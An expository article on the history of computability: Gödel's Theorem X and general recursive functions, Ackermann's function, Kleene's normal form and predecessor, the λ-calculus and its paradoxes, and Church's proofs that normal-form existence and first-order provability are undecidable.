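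The condition about mechanical checking was still informal in 1931. Gödel proved his theorem for systems whose axioms and rules are primitive recursive, and he believed it held much more widely. To state it for all formal systems, he needed an exact definition of a mechanical method, which logicians did not yet have.

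## Why did Gödel's theorem leave the decision problem open?

Gödel had shown that arithmetic is incomplete, but this does not imply that it is undecidable, meaning that no method can tell which sentences it proves. Nor does it imply a negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem.

A consistent theory is decidable if it is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence, and its proofs can be checked mechanically. To find out whether it proves a sentence A, one goes through all proofs in order of length until one ends in A or ¬A, which must eventually happen. If arithmetic had been complete, this search would have decided every arithmetical question. Gödel's theorem ruled out this method for arithmetic, but a theory can be decidable without being complete.

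Löwenheim's result shows that logic with only one-place predicates is decidable, yet this logic neither proves nor refutes Ackermann's formula ∃xFx → ∀xFx. The decision method returns "not provable" for both the formula and its negation.

A richer example is the theory of algebraically closed fields. A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0) under the usual laws. It is algebraically closed if every polynomial equation, such as x² + 1 = 0, has a solution in it. The complex numbers are an example. In some fields, adding enough 1s together gives 0, and the smallest number of 1s that does so is the field's characteristic, which is always a prime. All other fields have characteristic 0. The axioms for algebraically closed fields do not specify the characteristic, so the sentence 1 + 1 = 0 is independent of them.

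Tarski nevertheless found a decision method for this theory. Like Presburger's method, it removes quantifiers one at a time, until only equations between sums of 1s remain. For example, the sentence "1 has two different square roots" reduces to 1 + 1 ≠ 0, because the roots 1 and −1 are equal exactly when 1 + 1 = 0. This is true in every characteristic except 2, so the axioms prove neither the sentence nor its negation. In general, the reduced sentence contains only finitely many sums of 1s, so it is enough to check characteristic 0 and a finite number of primes.

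The Entscheidungsproblem also concerns a different system, pure logic, whereas Gödel's independent sentences are about whole numbers. To apply his result to the Entscheidungsproblem, one has to translate statements about numbers into formulas of pure logic. Gödel's 1931 paper contains such a translation.

### Theorem X

Gödel proved in Theorem X that for every primitive recursive property F, one can write down a first-order formula that is satisfiable if and only if F(x) holds for every whole number x.

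Since F is primitive recursive, there is a primitive recursive function c with c(x) = 0 exactly when F(x) holds. A finite chain of definitions leads from the successor function s to c. Gödel took the equations in this chain, added two axioms about s, and added the claim that c(x) is always 0. For a very simple c, the result is this list, in which each line applies to all x and y:

```
s(x) ≠ 0                  zero is not a successor
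s(x) = s(y) → x = y       different numbers have different successors
c(0) = 0                  definition of c
c(s(x)) = c(x)            definition of c
c(x) = 0                  the claim to test
```

He joined the lines with "and", let s and c stand for any functions, and replaced 0 with a variable preceded by "there is". The resulting formula no longer mentions numbers.

If the claim is true, the whole numbers satisfy the formula, with s and c as the original functions. Conversely, suppose that some other domain satisfies it. By the first two lines, applying s repeatedly to the object that takes the place of 0 never leads back to an earlier object, so the objects reached form a copy of the whole numbers. On this copy, the equations for c force it to have the same value as the original function at each step. By the last line, these values are all 0, so the claim is true.

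A false claim makes the formula unsatisfiable. If the fourth line were c(s(x)) = s(c(x)), then c(s(0)) would equal s(c(0)), which is s(0). The last line requires this value to be 0, but the first line rules that out, so no domain satisfies the formula.

Gödel's last step was to eliminate the function letters, because Hilbert and Ackermann's version of first-order logic has only predicates. He replaced c(x) = y with a relation Cxy and added the condition that each x stands in this relation to exactly one y. A formula that contains an equals sign can also be replaced by one without it that is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

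Gödel noted that a solution to the Entscheidungsproblem would settle some famous questions of the form "F(x) for every x", where F is primitive recursive. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form because a finite search can show whether any particular number is an exception. So does Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had yet proved.

Gödel used Theorem X to show that, for some first-order formulas, his system P proves neither that the formula is valid nor that it has a counterexample, meaning an interpretation in which it is false. By the completeness theorem, every formula has either a proof or a counterexample, so P sometimes fails to prove that a counterexample exists when one does. This is a limit on P alone, and a method that goes beyond P might decide these formulas.

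### The missing definition

Theorem X also applies to provability in P. P does not prove A exactly when no number y codes a proof of A, and "y does not code a proof of A" is a primitive recursive property of y. One can therefore construct a first-order formula that is satisfiable exactly when P does not prove A. A method for deciding satisfiability would thus decide provability in P, so showing that no method decides provability in P would answer the Entscheidungsproblem in the negative.

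Gödel's techniques come very close to showing that if the formal system P is consistent, no method decides what is provable in it. Suppose that some method does, and that P can represent it. Then there is a formula T(x) such that P proves T(⌜A⌝) if A is provable in P, and ¬T(⌜A⌝) if A is not. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which P proves D ↔ ¬T(⌜D⌝). If P proves D, it also proves T(⌜D⌝) and hence ¬D, so it is inconsistent. If P does not prove D, it proves ¬T(⌜D⌝) and hence D, which is a contradiction. So if P is consistent, no method that P can represent decides what P proves.

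P represents every primitive recursive method, so Gödel had the means in 1931 to show that no such method solves the Entscheidungsproblem. *Why Gödel Didn't Have Church's Thesis*, by the American logician Martin Davis (1982), examines why he went no further. Church's thesis is the later claim that one exactly defined class of functions contains everything that people can calculate by rule. Gödel had no such class, so he could not rule out a decision method of some other kind. The argument about D would have covered every method if he had had a definition of "method" under which P represents them all.

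### Ackermann's function

Gödel could not have taken primitive recursion as the definition of calculability. He remarked in 1931 that one can always decide whether a primitive recursive relation holds between given numbers. The converse is false, because some functions can be calculated by rule but not defined by primitive recursion.

In a 1925 lecture, Hilbert described a computable function that is not primitive recursive. Multiplication is repeated addition, taking powers is repeated multiplication, and one can continue this series without end by repeating each operation to get the next. Each operation in the series is primitive recursive, but Hilbert's function also takes the operation's position in the series as an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions* explains that he wanted it for an attempt to prove Cantor's conjecture about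 how many real numbers there are. Ackermann proved in 1928 that the function is not primitive recursive. The Romanian mathematician Gabriel Sudan had published another such function shortly before.

Most textbooks use a simpler version, which the Hungarian mathematician Rózsa Péter published in 1935:

```
A(0, y)         = y + 1
A(x + 1, 0)     = A(x, 1)
A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))
```

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
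|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| x = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| x = 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| x = 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3 | 2ⁿ − 3, where n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

The third equation takes each entry from the row above, in the column given by the entry to its left. For A(3, 1), the entry to the left is 5, and column 5 of row 2 contains 13, so A(3, 1) = 13. The calculation always ends, because anyone who can calculate every entry in one row can work out the next row from left to right. But the values soon become unmanageably large, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

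The function grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Each row repeats the one above it, so A(x + 1, y) is the result of y + 1 applications of row x, starting from 1. A step of primitive recursion also repeats a function, a number of times that depends on the input, so it can raise the rate of growth by only a few rows. Since a primitive recursive definition has finitely many steps, every primitive recursive function f stays below some row, so there is a k with f(y) < A(k, y) for every y. If A(y, y) were primitive recursive, some k would satisfy A(y, y) < A(k, y) for every y. Setting y = k gives A(k, k) < A(k, k), which is impossible.

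### Escaping from any list

Allowing further kinds of recursion, such as Ackermann's, adds functions but never yields every calculable one, because a version of Cantor's diagonal argument applies to each extension. Péter, for example, studied recursions on two variables, three variables and so on, and obtained more functions at each level.

Suppose that someone has an effective list of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, so that from any n one can work out instructions for calculating fₙ. Suppose also that each function has a value for every number. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. If the list begins with the functions 0, n, n² and 2ⁿ, the first values are:

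| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(n) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁(n) = n | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| f₂(n) = n² | 0 | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| f₃(n) = 2ⁿ | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |
| g(n) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Anyone can calculate g(n) by finding the instructions for fₙ, applying them to n, which always gives a result, and adding 1. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), Hilbert and Bernays applied this argument to the primitive recursive functions in 1934. One can list the definitions of these functions by Gödel number, and each definition guarantees a value for every input.

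By this argument, any definition of calculable functions leaves out a calculable function if one can recognise mechanically which instructions meet the definition and all such instructions give a value for every input.

### The Princeton lectures

Gödel proposed a wider definition in lectures at Princeton between February and May 1934. He needed it to extend his incompleteness theorem to formal systems in general. The definition allows any finite system of equations, whatever its pattern, as long as two fixed rules suffice to calculate the values.

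The left side of each equation is a function letter applied to numerals, variables or their successors, as in A(x + 1, 0). Rule 1 allows one to substitute a numeral for a variable throughout an equation. Rule 2 allows one to use a derived equation such as A(1, 0) = 2 to replace A(1, 0) by 2 on the right side of another equation. A function f is general recursive if, from some system of equations, one can use these rules to derive f's value for every input and can never derive a different value.

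Péter's equations are such a system, and these lines derive A(1, 1) = 3:

```
1.  A(0, 1) = 2               first equation, rule 1
2.  A(1, 0) = A(0, 1)         second equation, rule 1
3.  A(1, 0) = 2               from 2 and 1 by rule 2
4.  A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0))   third equation, rule 1
5.  A(1, 1) = A(0, 2)         from 4 and 3 by rule 2
6.  A(0, 2) = 3               first equation, rule 1
7.  A(1, 1) = 3               from 5 and 6 by rule 2
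```

Ackermann's function is therefore general recursive, and so is every primitive recursive function, since its definition consists of equations of the permitted form. The equations may also define two functions in terms of each other. For example, f(0) = 0, h(x) = f(x) + 1 and f(x + 1) = h(x) + 1 together make f(x) equal to 2x. Some systems of equations don't define a function, because one can derive more than one value for an input, as with f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1, or no value at all, as with f(x) = f(x).

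Gödel credited part of the idea to Herbrand, who had written to him on 7 April 1931. Gödel answered on 25 July, two days before Herbrand died in a climbing accident at 23. As Gödel described it in the lectures, Herbrand suggested that a function is recursive if it is the only solution of a system of equations. However, a function can be the only solution without being calculable from the equations. For example, the only solution of f(x) = f(x) + f(x) in whole numbers is the function that is always 0. But Gödel's rules never yield f(3) = 0 from this equation, because replacing f(3) on the right side requires having already derived its value.

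Herbrand may not have overlooked this. Sieg (2005), in *Only Two Letters*, points out that Gödel's report of the letter differs from what Herbrand published at the time, where he wanted an intuitionistic proof that the equations determine the function. Intuitionistic reasoning accepts that something exists only if one can construct it, so such a proof might be expected to provide a way to calculate the function's values. But Herbrand did not specify a formal system for these proofs, so the use of equations came from him and the two rules came from Gödel.

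Gödel did not claim to have defined calculability. In the lectures, he noted that a finite procedure can compute any recursive function. He added in a footnote that the converse seemed to be true if other kinds of recursion were admitted, but nobody could prove it without a definition of finite computation, so it served only as "a heuristic principle". Zach likewise concludes that Gödel first offered general recursiveness as an account of recursion, not of everything calculable. Stephen Kleene's *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981) quotes a 1965 letter to Davis in which Gödel recalled that in 1934 he was "not at all convinced that my concept of recursion comprises all possible recursions".

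### Kleene's normal form

Kleene, who had taken notes at the lectures with Rosser, proved in 1936 that every general recursive function has the same simple form, however complicated its equations are. The form uses an operator μ, where μy means "the least y such that". In a later and slightly simpler version, Kleene's theorem is that for every general recursive function f there is a number e such that, for every x,

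```
f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))
```

Here e is the Gödel number of a system of equations for f. The relation T(e, x, y) holds if y codes a derivation, from that system, of an equation giving the value of f at x. The function U extracts this value from the last line of the derivation. For Péter's equations with inputs 1 and 1, a two-variable version of T would hold when y codes the seven lines above, and U would give 3.

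T and U are primitive recursive for the same reason as Gödel's relation "x is a proof of y". Only the search for a y that satisfies T has no limit known in advance. Kleene's theorem shows that every general recursive function can be obtained by adding a single unlimited search to primitive recursion.

### Partial functions

An unlimited search may never end. For example, μy(y · y = x) has the value 3 when x is 9 but no value when x is 10, because no whole number has 10 as its square. For a general recursive function, the system of equations must guarantee that every search ends. Kleene dropped this requirement in work from 1936 that he published in 1938, which allowed partial functions, those that may lack a value for some inputs. His partial recursive functions are those of the form U(μy T(e, x, y)) for any number e.

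These functions form an effective list φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, where φₑ is the function with number e. If e codes no usable system of equations, φₑ has no values. Defining g(n) = φₙ(n) + 1, as before, does not give a function outside this list. To calculate g(n), one searches for the value of φₙ(n) and adds 1 if the search ends, so g is itself partial recursive and appears on the list as φⱼ for some j. If φⱼ(j) had a value, that value would equal itself plus 1. Therefore φⱼ(j) has no value, and there is no contradiction.

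The function g can be defined for every n by letting g(n) be 0 whenever φₙ(n) has no value. It then differs from every φₙ at n, so it is not partial recursive. But one could calculate g if one knew, for each n, whether the search for φₙ(n) ever ends, so no general recursive function answers that question correctly for every n.

The list also cannot be restricted to the functions that always have a value. If a general recursive function listed only such functions and included every general recursive one, the original diagonal argument would produce a general recursive function missing from the list. So there is no general way to recognise which systems of equations define a function with a value for every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a drawback of Gödel's definition, and one reason why later logicians preferred Kleene's partial functions. But the same limitation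 prevents the diagonal argument from producing a calculable function outside the definition, and any definition that covers every calculable function must share it.

Kleene had already come across this in Princeton, when Church proposed that the calculable functions are exactly those definable in his own notation, the λ-calculus. Kleene tried to refute him with a diagonal argument, but soon saw that he could not carry out the construction by an effective method and, as he recalled, "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

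## How did a failed system of logic give the first definition of what can be calculated?

The λ-calculus was originally part of a much larger system of logic, which Church developed as a research fellow in 1928–29 and published in *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (1932). He hoped the system would serve as a foundation for mathematics. It turned out to be inconsistent, but the part that dealt with functions, the λ-calculus, survived, and in 1934 Church proposed it as a definition of calculability.

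Russell had avoided his paradox by sorting objects into types, so that no property could apply to itself. Church thought this artificial. He let a function apply to anything, including itself, and instead restricted the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Let R be the property of not applying to itself, so that R(F) means ¬F(F) for any property F. Then R(R) means ¬R(R), which is Russell's paradox in another form. Church tried to avoid the contradiction by allowing R(R) to be neither true nor false, because a function may have no value for some arguments.

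Church could not prove the system consistent, and he proposed to test it empirically, by deriving its consequences in detail and seeing whether a contradiction appeared. He very soon found one in his first list of axioms, and he published a revised list in 1933 (Seldin 2008, *The Logic of Curry and Church*).

In the autumn of 1931, while Church was teaching a course on his system to a small class that included Kleene and Rosser, von Neumann gave a talk in Princeton on Gödel's theorems. Kleene recalled that Church immediately thought Gödel's second theorem might not apply to a system so different from *Principia Mathematica*. Church wrote the same to Gödel in July 1932, adding that the only evidence for the consistency of *Principia* was that people had used it for years without finding a contradiction, and that an equal amount of work on his own system would provide as much. Zach considers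 Church's doubt about the second theorem justified at the time, since Gödel had only sketched the proof.

### Terms and reduction

Mathematicians use an expression such as x² + 1 to mean either its value for each number x, as in "x² + 1 is at least 1", or the function itself, as in "x² + 1 is continuous". Church wrote λx.x² + 1 for the function. Applying it to 3 means replacing x with 3, so (λx.x² + 1)(3) is 3² + 1, or 10. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*, Church gave two accounts of why he chose the letter λ, that it developed from a cap over the variable and that he needed a symbol and happened to pick it.

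The λ-calculus keeps only this notation. It has no numbers, no addition and no logical symbols. Its expressions, called terms, arise in three ways:

- Every variable is a term.
- If M and N are terms, so is M(N), the result of applying M to N.
- If M is a term in which x occurs free, then λx.M is a term, the function that takes x to M.

An occurrence of x is bound if it lies within a part that begins with λx, and free otherwise. A function of two variables is a function whose values are functions, so λf.λx.M takes f first and then x. The notation λfx.M is short for λf.λx.M, and M(N, P) is short for M(N)(P).

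Calculation consists of a single kind of step, reduction, which replaces a part of the form (λx.M)(N) with M, substituting N for every free x in M. For example, (λx.x(x))(z) ⇒ z(z), where ⇒ means "reduces to". One may also rename bound variables, since λx.x and λy.y are the same function, and sometimes this is necessary before substituting. Applying λx.λy.x(y) to a variable y should give a function that applies that y to its input. Substituting directly gives λy.y(y), in which the outside y has become bound. Renaming the bound y to z first avoids this: (λx.λz.x(z))(y) ⇒ λz.y(z).

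A term is in normal form if no part of it can be reduced. Some terms never reach a normal form. For example, (λx.x(x))(λx.x(x)), which logicians call Ω, reduces to itself, so its reduction never ends.

Many terms contain several parts that one could reduce next, and the order might conceivably affect the result. Here are two ways to reduce the same term:

```
outer part first:
(λx.x(x))((λy.y)(z))  ⇒  ((λy.y)(z))((λy.y)(z))  ⇒  z((λy.y)(z))  ⇒  z(z)

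inner part first:
(λx.x(x))((λy.y)(z))  ⇒  (λx.x(x))(z)  ⇒  z(z)
```

Church and Rosser proved that if a term A reduces to B by one path and to C by another, there is a term D to which both B and C reduce. If B and C are both in normal form, neither reduces any further, so both must be D. A term therefore has at most one normal form, apart from the names of bound variables.

Theorem II of Church's main paper on the subject, *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936), is a stronger claim, that if a term has a normal form, every sequence of reductions eventually reaches it. Breitner, in *A Mistake in Church's Paper* (2011), thought he had found a counterexample. The function λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first. When it is applied to λx.x and Ω, reducing the outer part gives λx.x, which is in normal form, but reducing Ω repeatedly never ends.

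A reader of Breitner's page explained why the supposed counterexample fails. Church's 1936 rules allow λx.M only if x occurs free in M. Since y does not occur in the body of λy.x, the counterexample is not a term of his system. No function in that system can ignore its input. The same condition gives his Theorem III, that every part of a term with a normal form has a normal form. Kleene had introduced the condition in 1934, and most later authors dropped it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the condition changes no properties of the calculus, which is wrong for these two theorems.

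### Numbers as terms

At the end of his 1933 paper, Church found terms that can stand for the positive whole numbers:

```
1  =  λfx.f(x)
2  =  λfx.f(f(x))
3  =  λfx.f(f(f(x)))
```

The numeral for n takes a function f and applies it n times. Church's numerals start at 1. Under the 1936 rules, λfx.x could not have been zero anyway, because f does not occur in λx.x. From here on, a number inside a term stands for its numeral.

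The successor function, which adds 1, is S = λnfx.f(n(f, x)). It applies f to x n times and then once more. This is the calculation for 2:

```
S(2)  =  (λnfx.f(n(f, x)))(2)
      ⇒  λfx.f(2(f, x))                  2 replaces n
      =  λfx.f((λgy.g(g(y)))(f, x))      2 written out, with its variables renamed
      ⇒  λfx.f((λy.f(f(y)))(x))          f replaces g
      ⇒  λfx.f(f(f(x)))                  x replaces y
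      =  3
```

Addition is λmn.n(S, m), which applies the successor function n times to m. For example, 3 plus 2 becomes 2(S, 3), then S(S(3)), and finally 5. A function on numbers is λ-definable if there is a term F such that F(m) reduces to r whenever the function takes m to r.

Church defined addition with λ-terms alone, but for multiplication and subtraction he also used ι, a symbol of his logic that means "the object such that". Multiplication can be defined without ι, as λmnf.n(m(f)), but it was not obvious how to define subtraction without it.

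### Kleene's predecessor function

In January 1932 Kleene began a doctoral thesis on the theory of whole numbers in Church's system. He had to prove that numbers with the same successor are equal. This is easy with a predecessor function P, for which P(S(n)) = n. If S(m) = S(n), applying P to both sides gives m = n. But in Church's system the numeral n applies a function n times, and it is hard to see how to use it to apply the function one time fewer.

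Kleene first suggested different numerals that made the predecessor easy. Church rejected them, because he had chosen his own so that repeating an operation would be easy. Kleene then found a solution with Church's numerals while at the dentist's. He represented three numbers a, b and c by one term, which applies h to x c times, then g b times, then f a times. Let t be such a triple and let I be λy.y, which returns its input unchanged. Then t(I, f, I, x) applies f exactly b times, because the other two functions have no effect. This makes it possible to recover any of the three numbers, and to write a term G that turns (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1):

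```
G  =  λtfghx.t(I, f, I, t(I, I, g, h(t(I, I, h, x))))
```

To find the predecessor of n, one applies G n times to the triple (1, 1, 1) and takes the first number:

| Times applied | Triple | First number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 3) | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 3, 4) | 2 |
| 4 | (3, 4, 5) | 3 |

The predecessor of 4 is therefore 3. The number 1 has no predecessor in this system, and Kleene defined P(1) as 1. The full term is λn.H(n(G, A)), where A is the triple (1, 1, 1) and H is λtfx.t(f, I, I, x). Textbooks now give a shorter term, but it contains a function that discards its input.

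When Kleene showed Church the result, Church said that he had just about convinced himself that no such term existed. They then began to ask which functions are λ-definable without the rest of the logic, and Kleene spent the following months finding out. One obstacle was definition by cases, "if this, then A, otherwise B", since the calculus cannot discard the unwanted alternative. Rosser had shown that every term is convertible to one built from variables and two fixed terms. Kleene used this to take the unwanted alternative apart until its pieces disappeared, a method that works whenever A and B have the same free variables. With cases, repetition and the predecessor, he could define every primitive recursive function.

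He also found a term that carries out an unlimited search. Suppose a term D gives 2 for numbers with some property and 1 for all others. Kleene's search term, here called Search, behaves like this:

```
if D(k) ⇒ 2,   then   Search(D, k)  ⇒  k
if D(k) ⇒ 1,   then   Search(D, k)  ⇒  Search(D, k + 1)
```

The search for the number whose square is 9 starts with Search(D, 1), which reduces to Search(D, 2), then Search(D, 3), then 3. If 9 is replaced by 10, the reduction never ends, which is why Kleene named the term after perpetual motion.

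Search terms turn open questions about numbers into questions about normal forms. Let D(k) give 2 exactly if 2k + 2 is not the sum of two primes. Then Search(D, 1) has a normal form if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If instead D(k) gives 2 exactly when k codes a proof of some formula in *Principia Mathematica*, Search(D, 1) has a normal form if and only if the formula is provable. A method for telling whether any given term has a normal form would therefore settle a great part of mathematics. In about 1932, Kleene raised with Church the problem of finding such a method. He also raised the related problem of telling whether two terms convert into each other, meaning that one can get from the first to the second by reductions, reductions in reverse and renaming. Kleene made some unsuccessful attempts at the second problem.

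### The contradiction

By the autumn of 1933 Kleene and Rosser suspected that Church's revised logic was inconsistent too. They proved it in the spring of 1934 and published the proof in 1935. The proof rests on a paradox that the French mathematician Jules Richard published in 1905. In a simple version, one lists every function on the whole numbers that some language can define, and applies the diagonal argument to the list. This produces a function that is missing from the list, although the same language can define it.

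In ordinary language one can blame the paradox on the vagueness of "definition". Kleene and Rosser removed the vagueness with Gödel's coding. Church's system could list the terms that it proved to be functions on the whole numbers, and could prove that every term on the list is such a function. It could then prove that g is also such a function, which puts g on the list and yields a contradiction. The proof also applied to the logic that the American logician Haskell Curry was then developing from similar ideas.

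Curry later found a much shorter contradiction, which shows that giving up the law of excluded middle is not enough. Take any system that combines λ-terms with the ordinary rules for "if … then". For any sentence B, let C be λx.(x(x) → B) and let X be C(C):

```
1.  X reduces to X → B        C applied to itself
2.  X → X                     logic
3.  X → (X → B)               from 2, since X and X → B convert into each other
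4.  X → B                     from 3 by logic
5.  X                         from 4, by converting back
6.  B                         from 4 and 5
```

The system therefore proves every sentence, and at no point does the argument assume that X is either true or false.

Church had been right that Gödel's second theorem did not apply to his logic, but only because his logic was inconsistent and the theorem covers only consistent systems.

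Kleene rewrote his thesis to separate the λ-calculus from the failed logic. The calculus has no "not", "and" or "there is", so it has no sentences that could contradict each other. Its worst possible failure would be for all terms to convert into one another. The Church–Rosser theorem rules this out, because it implies that different terms in normal form, such as the numerals 1 and 2, do not convert into each other. Church gave up on a logic without types, but in 1940 he based a logic with types on the λ-calculus.

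### Church's proposal

Every λ-definable function is effectively calculable, because reducing F(n) step by step is a routine that anyone can follow. Kleene's results suggested the converse. In two years, he had found a term for each calculable function that he or Church could think of, and for each way of making new calculable functions from old ones. By late 1933 Church was beginning to suspect that every calculable function had such a term. In early 1934 he proposed that the λ-definable functions are exactly the effectively calculable ones.

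Gödel was visiting Princeton that year, and Church proposed the idea to him. In a letter to Kleene of November 1935, Church recalled that Gödel had regarded it "as thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had then offered to prove that λ-definability included any definition Gödel could propose that seemed even partly satisfactory. As Church remembered it, Gödel's only idea at the time was to treat calculability as an undefined notion and state axioms for its accepted properties. Gödel had reason to doubt Church's proposal, because although Kleene had shown that the class was large, neither his results nor the definition of a term explained why a person following rules could not calculate something else.

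Kleene tried to refute the proposal with a diagonal argument. He failed because calculating the function he had constructed would have required knowing whether the nth term, applied to n, ever reduces to a numeral.

Gödel gave his own definition, the general recursive functions, in his lectures that spring, and Church could then keep his promise. Kleene did most of the proof that the two definitions give the same functions. To show that every recursive function can be defined by a λ-term, he expressed its calculation in λ-terms, using primitive recursion and a search. For the converse, suppose that a term F defines a function. One can list everything that F(n) converts into, code each item as a Gödel number and search for the first numeral. Gödel's methods show that each of these operations is recursive, so the function is recursive too.

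Church did not announce the proposal publicly until April 1935. The abstract of Sieg's *Step by Recursive Step* notes that Church stated it in terms of recursive functions, although a year earlier he had used λ-definability. He remarks in his 1936 paper that one could carry out the whole argument with λ-definability alone, so he had no mathematical need to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* suggests that he was probably responding to Gödel's doubts.

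In print, Church presented the identification as a definition, "thought to be justified" so far as anyone can justify a formal definition of an intuitive notion. As evidence for it, he cited the equivalence of two very different definitions that he considered equally natural. He also argued that any function calculated by recursive steps is itself recursive.

### No method finds out which terms have a normal form

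With an exact definition, Church could prove that a problem has no solution. He showed that no recursive function determines, for every term, whether it has a normal form. If every calculable function is recursive, no effective method can determine this either.

One can list all the terms that have a normal form. For each term already in normal form, one lists the terms that convert into it. This gives infinitely many lists, which one can merge into a single list A₁, A₂, A₃, … by taking the first item of the first list, then the next item from each of the first two, and so on.

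Now suppose that there is a method for telling whether any term has a normal form. One can then also tell whether a term reduces to a numeral. If the method's answer is no, the term does not. If the answer is yes, one reduces the term until it reaches its normal form and looks at the result. The following function is therefore calculable:

```
E(n)  =  1        if Aₙ(n) reduces to no numeral
E(n)  =  m + 1    if Aₙ(n) reduces to the numeral m
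```

If the list began with the four terms below, the first values would be as follows. The third row uses the fact that applying a numeral m to a numeral n gives nᵐ.

| n | Aₙ | Aₙ(n) reduces to | E(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the successor function S | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | λx.x | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | λx.x(x) | 27 | 28 |
| 4 | λx.x(λy.y) | λx.x, which is not a numeral | 1 |

Since E is calculable, it is recursive, so some term e defines it. The term e(1) reduces to a numeral, so it has a normal form. By Theorem III, every part of e(1) has a normal form, including e. Therefore e is on the list as Aₖ for some k.

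The term e(k) is the same as Aₖ(k), and it reduces to the numeral for E(k). If it reduces to no numeral, then E(k) = 1, so it reduces to 1, a contradiction. If it reduces to m, then E(k) = m + 1, so it reduces to both m and m + 1, which the Church–Rosser theorem rules out. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such method.

E is almost the same function that Kleene had used to try to refute the proposal. Kleene had found that he could not calculate his function, and Church, having accepted the definition, concluded that nobody could calculate it.

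The step from e(1) to e depends on the rule against discarding inputs. If terms could discard inputs, λn.n(λu.z, Ω) would have no normal form, because it contains Ω, but applying it to 1 would give z. A proof for the modern λ-calculus, which allows this, needs a slightly different argument.

Reduction still confirms every case in which a term has a normal form, just as a search through proofs confirms every valid formula, but it does not settle every case in which a term has none. Rosser pointed out that the terms without a normal form cannot be effectively listed. With such a list, one could run it alongside A₁, A₂, A₃ … and wait for a given term to appear in one of the two, which would be a decision method, and no such method exists.

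Church observed that no one can ever prove, for a particular term, that it is impossible to find out whether it has a normal form. If the term had one, reduction would eventually reach it, so such a proof would show that the term has no normal form and thereby answer the question. But no single method can answer it for all terms. Church even thought there was room for doubt whether the function that gives the right answer for every term can meaningfully be said to exist.

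Deciding whether two terms convert into each other is also an unsolvable problem. From any term C, one can construct a second term that searches the terms C converts into for a normal form and reduces to 1 if it finds one. The second term converts into 1 exactly if C has a normal form, so a method for deciding convertibility would also solve the normal-form problem.

This brought Church close to the Entscheidungsproblem. A formal system with enough arithmetic can express, through Gödel numbers, the statement that A converts into B. If A converts into B, the system can prove it by setting out the steps. If it does not, an ω-consistent system will not prove that it does. A method for deciding what such a system proves would therefore also decide convertibility, which no method can do. Church concluded that if *Principia Mathematica* is ω-consistent, no method decides what it proves. Rosser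 showed in the same year that ordinary consistency is enough.

### From terms to first-order logic

Pure first-order logic has no arithmetic, so this argument does not apply to it directly. Church dealt with this case in a two-page paper, *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He put just enough arithmetic for convertibility into finitely many axioms, then moved the axioms into the formula to be tested.

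A fixed procedure can list, for each term, all the terms it converts into. Let c(x, y) be the Gödel number of the xth term on the list for the term with number y. The function c is recursive, so finitely many equations define it, with the help of some auxiliary functions. Church added symbols to first-order logic for the number 1, equality, the successor function, c and the auxiliary functions. He also added the defining equations and two principles of equality as axioms, and called the resulting system L.

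Let a and b be the Gödel numbers of two terms A and B, and consider the sentence

```
∃x  c(x, ā) = b̄
```

which expresses that B is somewhere on the list for A. If A converts into B, then B has some place n on the list. L can calculate c(n̄, ā) from the equations and so proves the sentence. If A does not convert into B, the sentence is false. All the axioms of L are true of the positive whole numbers, so L does not prove it. (Church did not argue from truth. He relied on a restricted form of ω-consistency that Bernays had proved for systems like L.) A decision method for L would therefore decide convertibility, and there is none.

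L has only finitely many axioms. Church replaced its function symbols with relations, as Gödel had done in his Theorem X, and joined the axioms with "and". He then replaced 1 with a variable, and the equals sign and the other relations with ordinary predicate letters. This turns the axioms into a single formula U of pure first-order logic, and the same replacements turn the sentence being tested into a formula R. L proves the sentence if and only if first-order logic proves U → R, so a decision method for first-order logic would also decide L. Since no effective method decides L, none can tell whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable.

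Bernays found a mistake in this last step. Church had written some axioms with free variables, such as x = x, meaning that every object equals itself. This works when the axiom stands alone, but not when it is put inside an implication. For example, a theory whose only axiom is Fx, meaning that everything is F, proves Fz. But pure logic does not prove Fx → Fz, because one object may be F while another is not. It does prove ∀xFx → Fz.

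In his *Correction to A note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Church put the missing quantifiers in front of each axiom. One axiom allowed equals to replace each other in any formula F, but first-order logic cannot quantify over F. Church replaced this axiom, as Bernays had suggested, with finitely many axioms that cover the symbols of L one by one, such as the axiom that if x = y, then x and y have the same successor. The theorem did not change.

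Bernays also persuaded Church to separate the parts of the argument that give explicit constructions from those that do not. Church had proved his result for provability, and in the *Note* he extended it to validity using Gödel's completeness theorem. Because the proof of that theorem is not constructive, Church did not regard the version about validity as definitively settled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He gave a way around this difficulty in a 1973 note. Most logicians accept the completeness theorem, and for them Church's result answers the question for both provability and validity.

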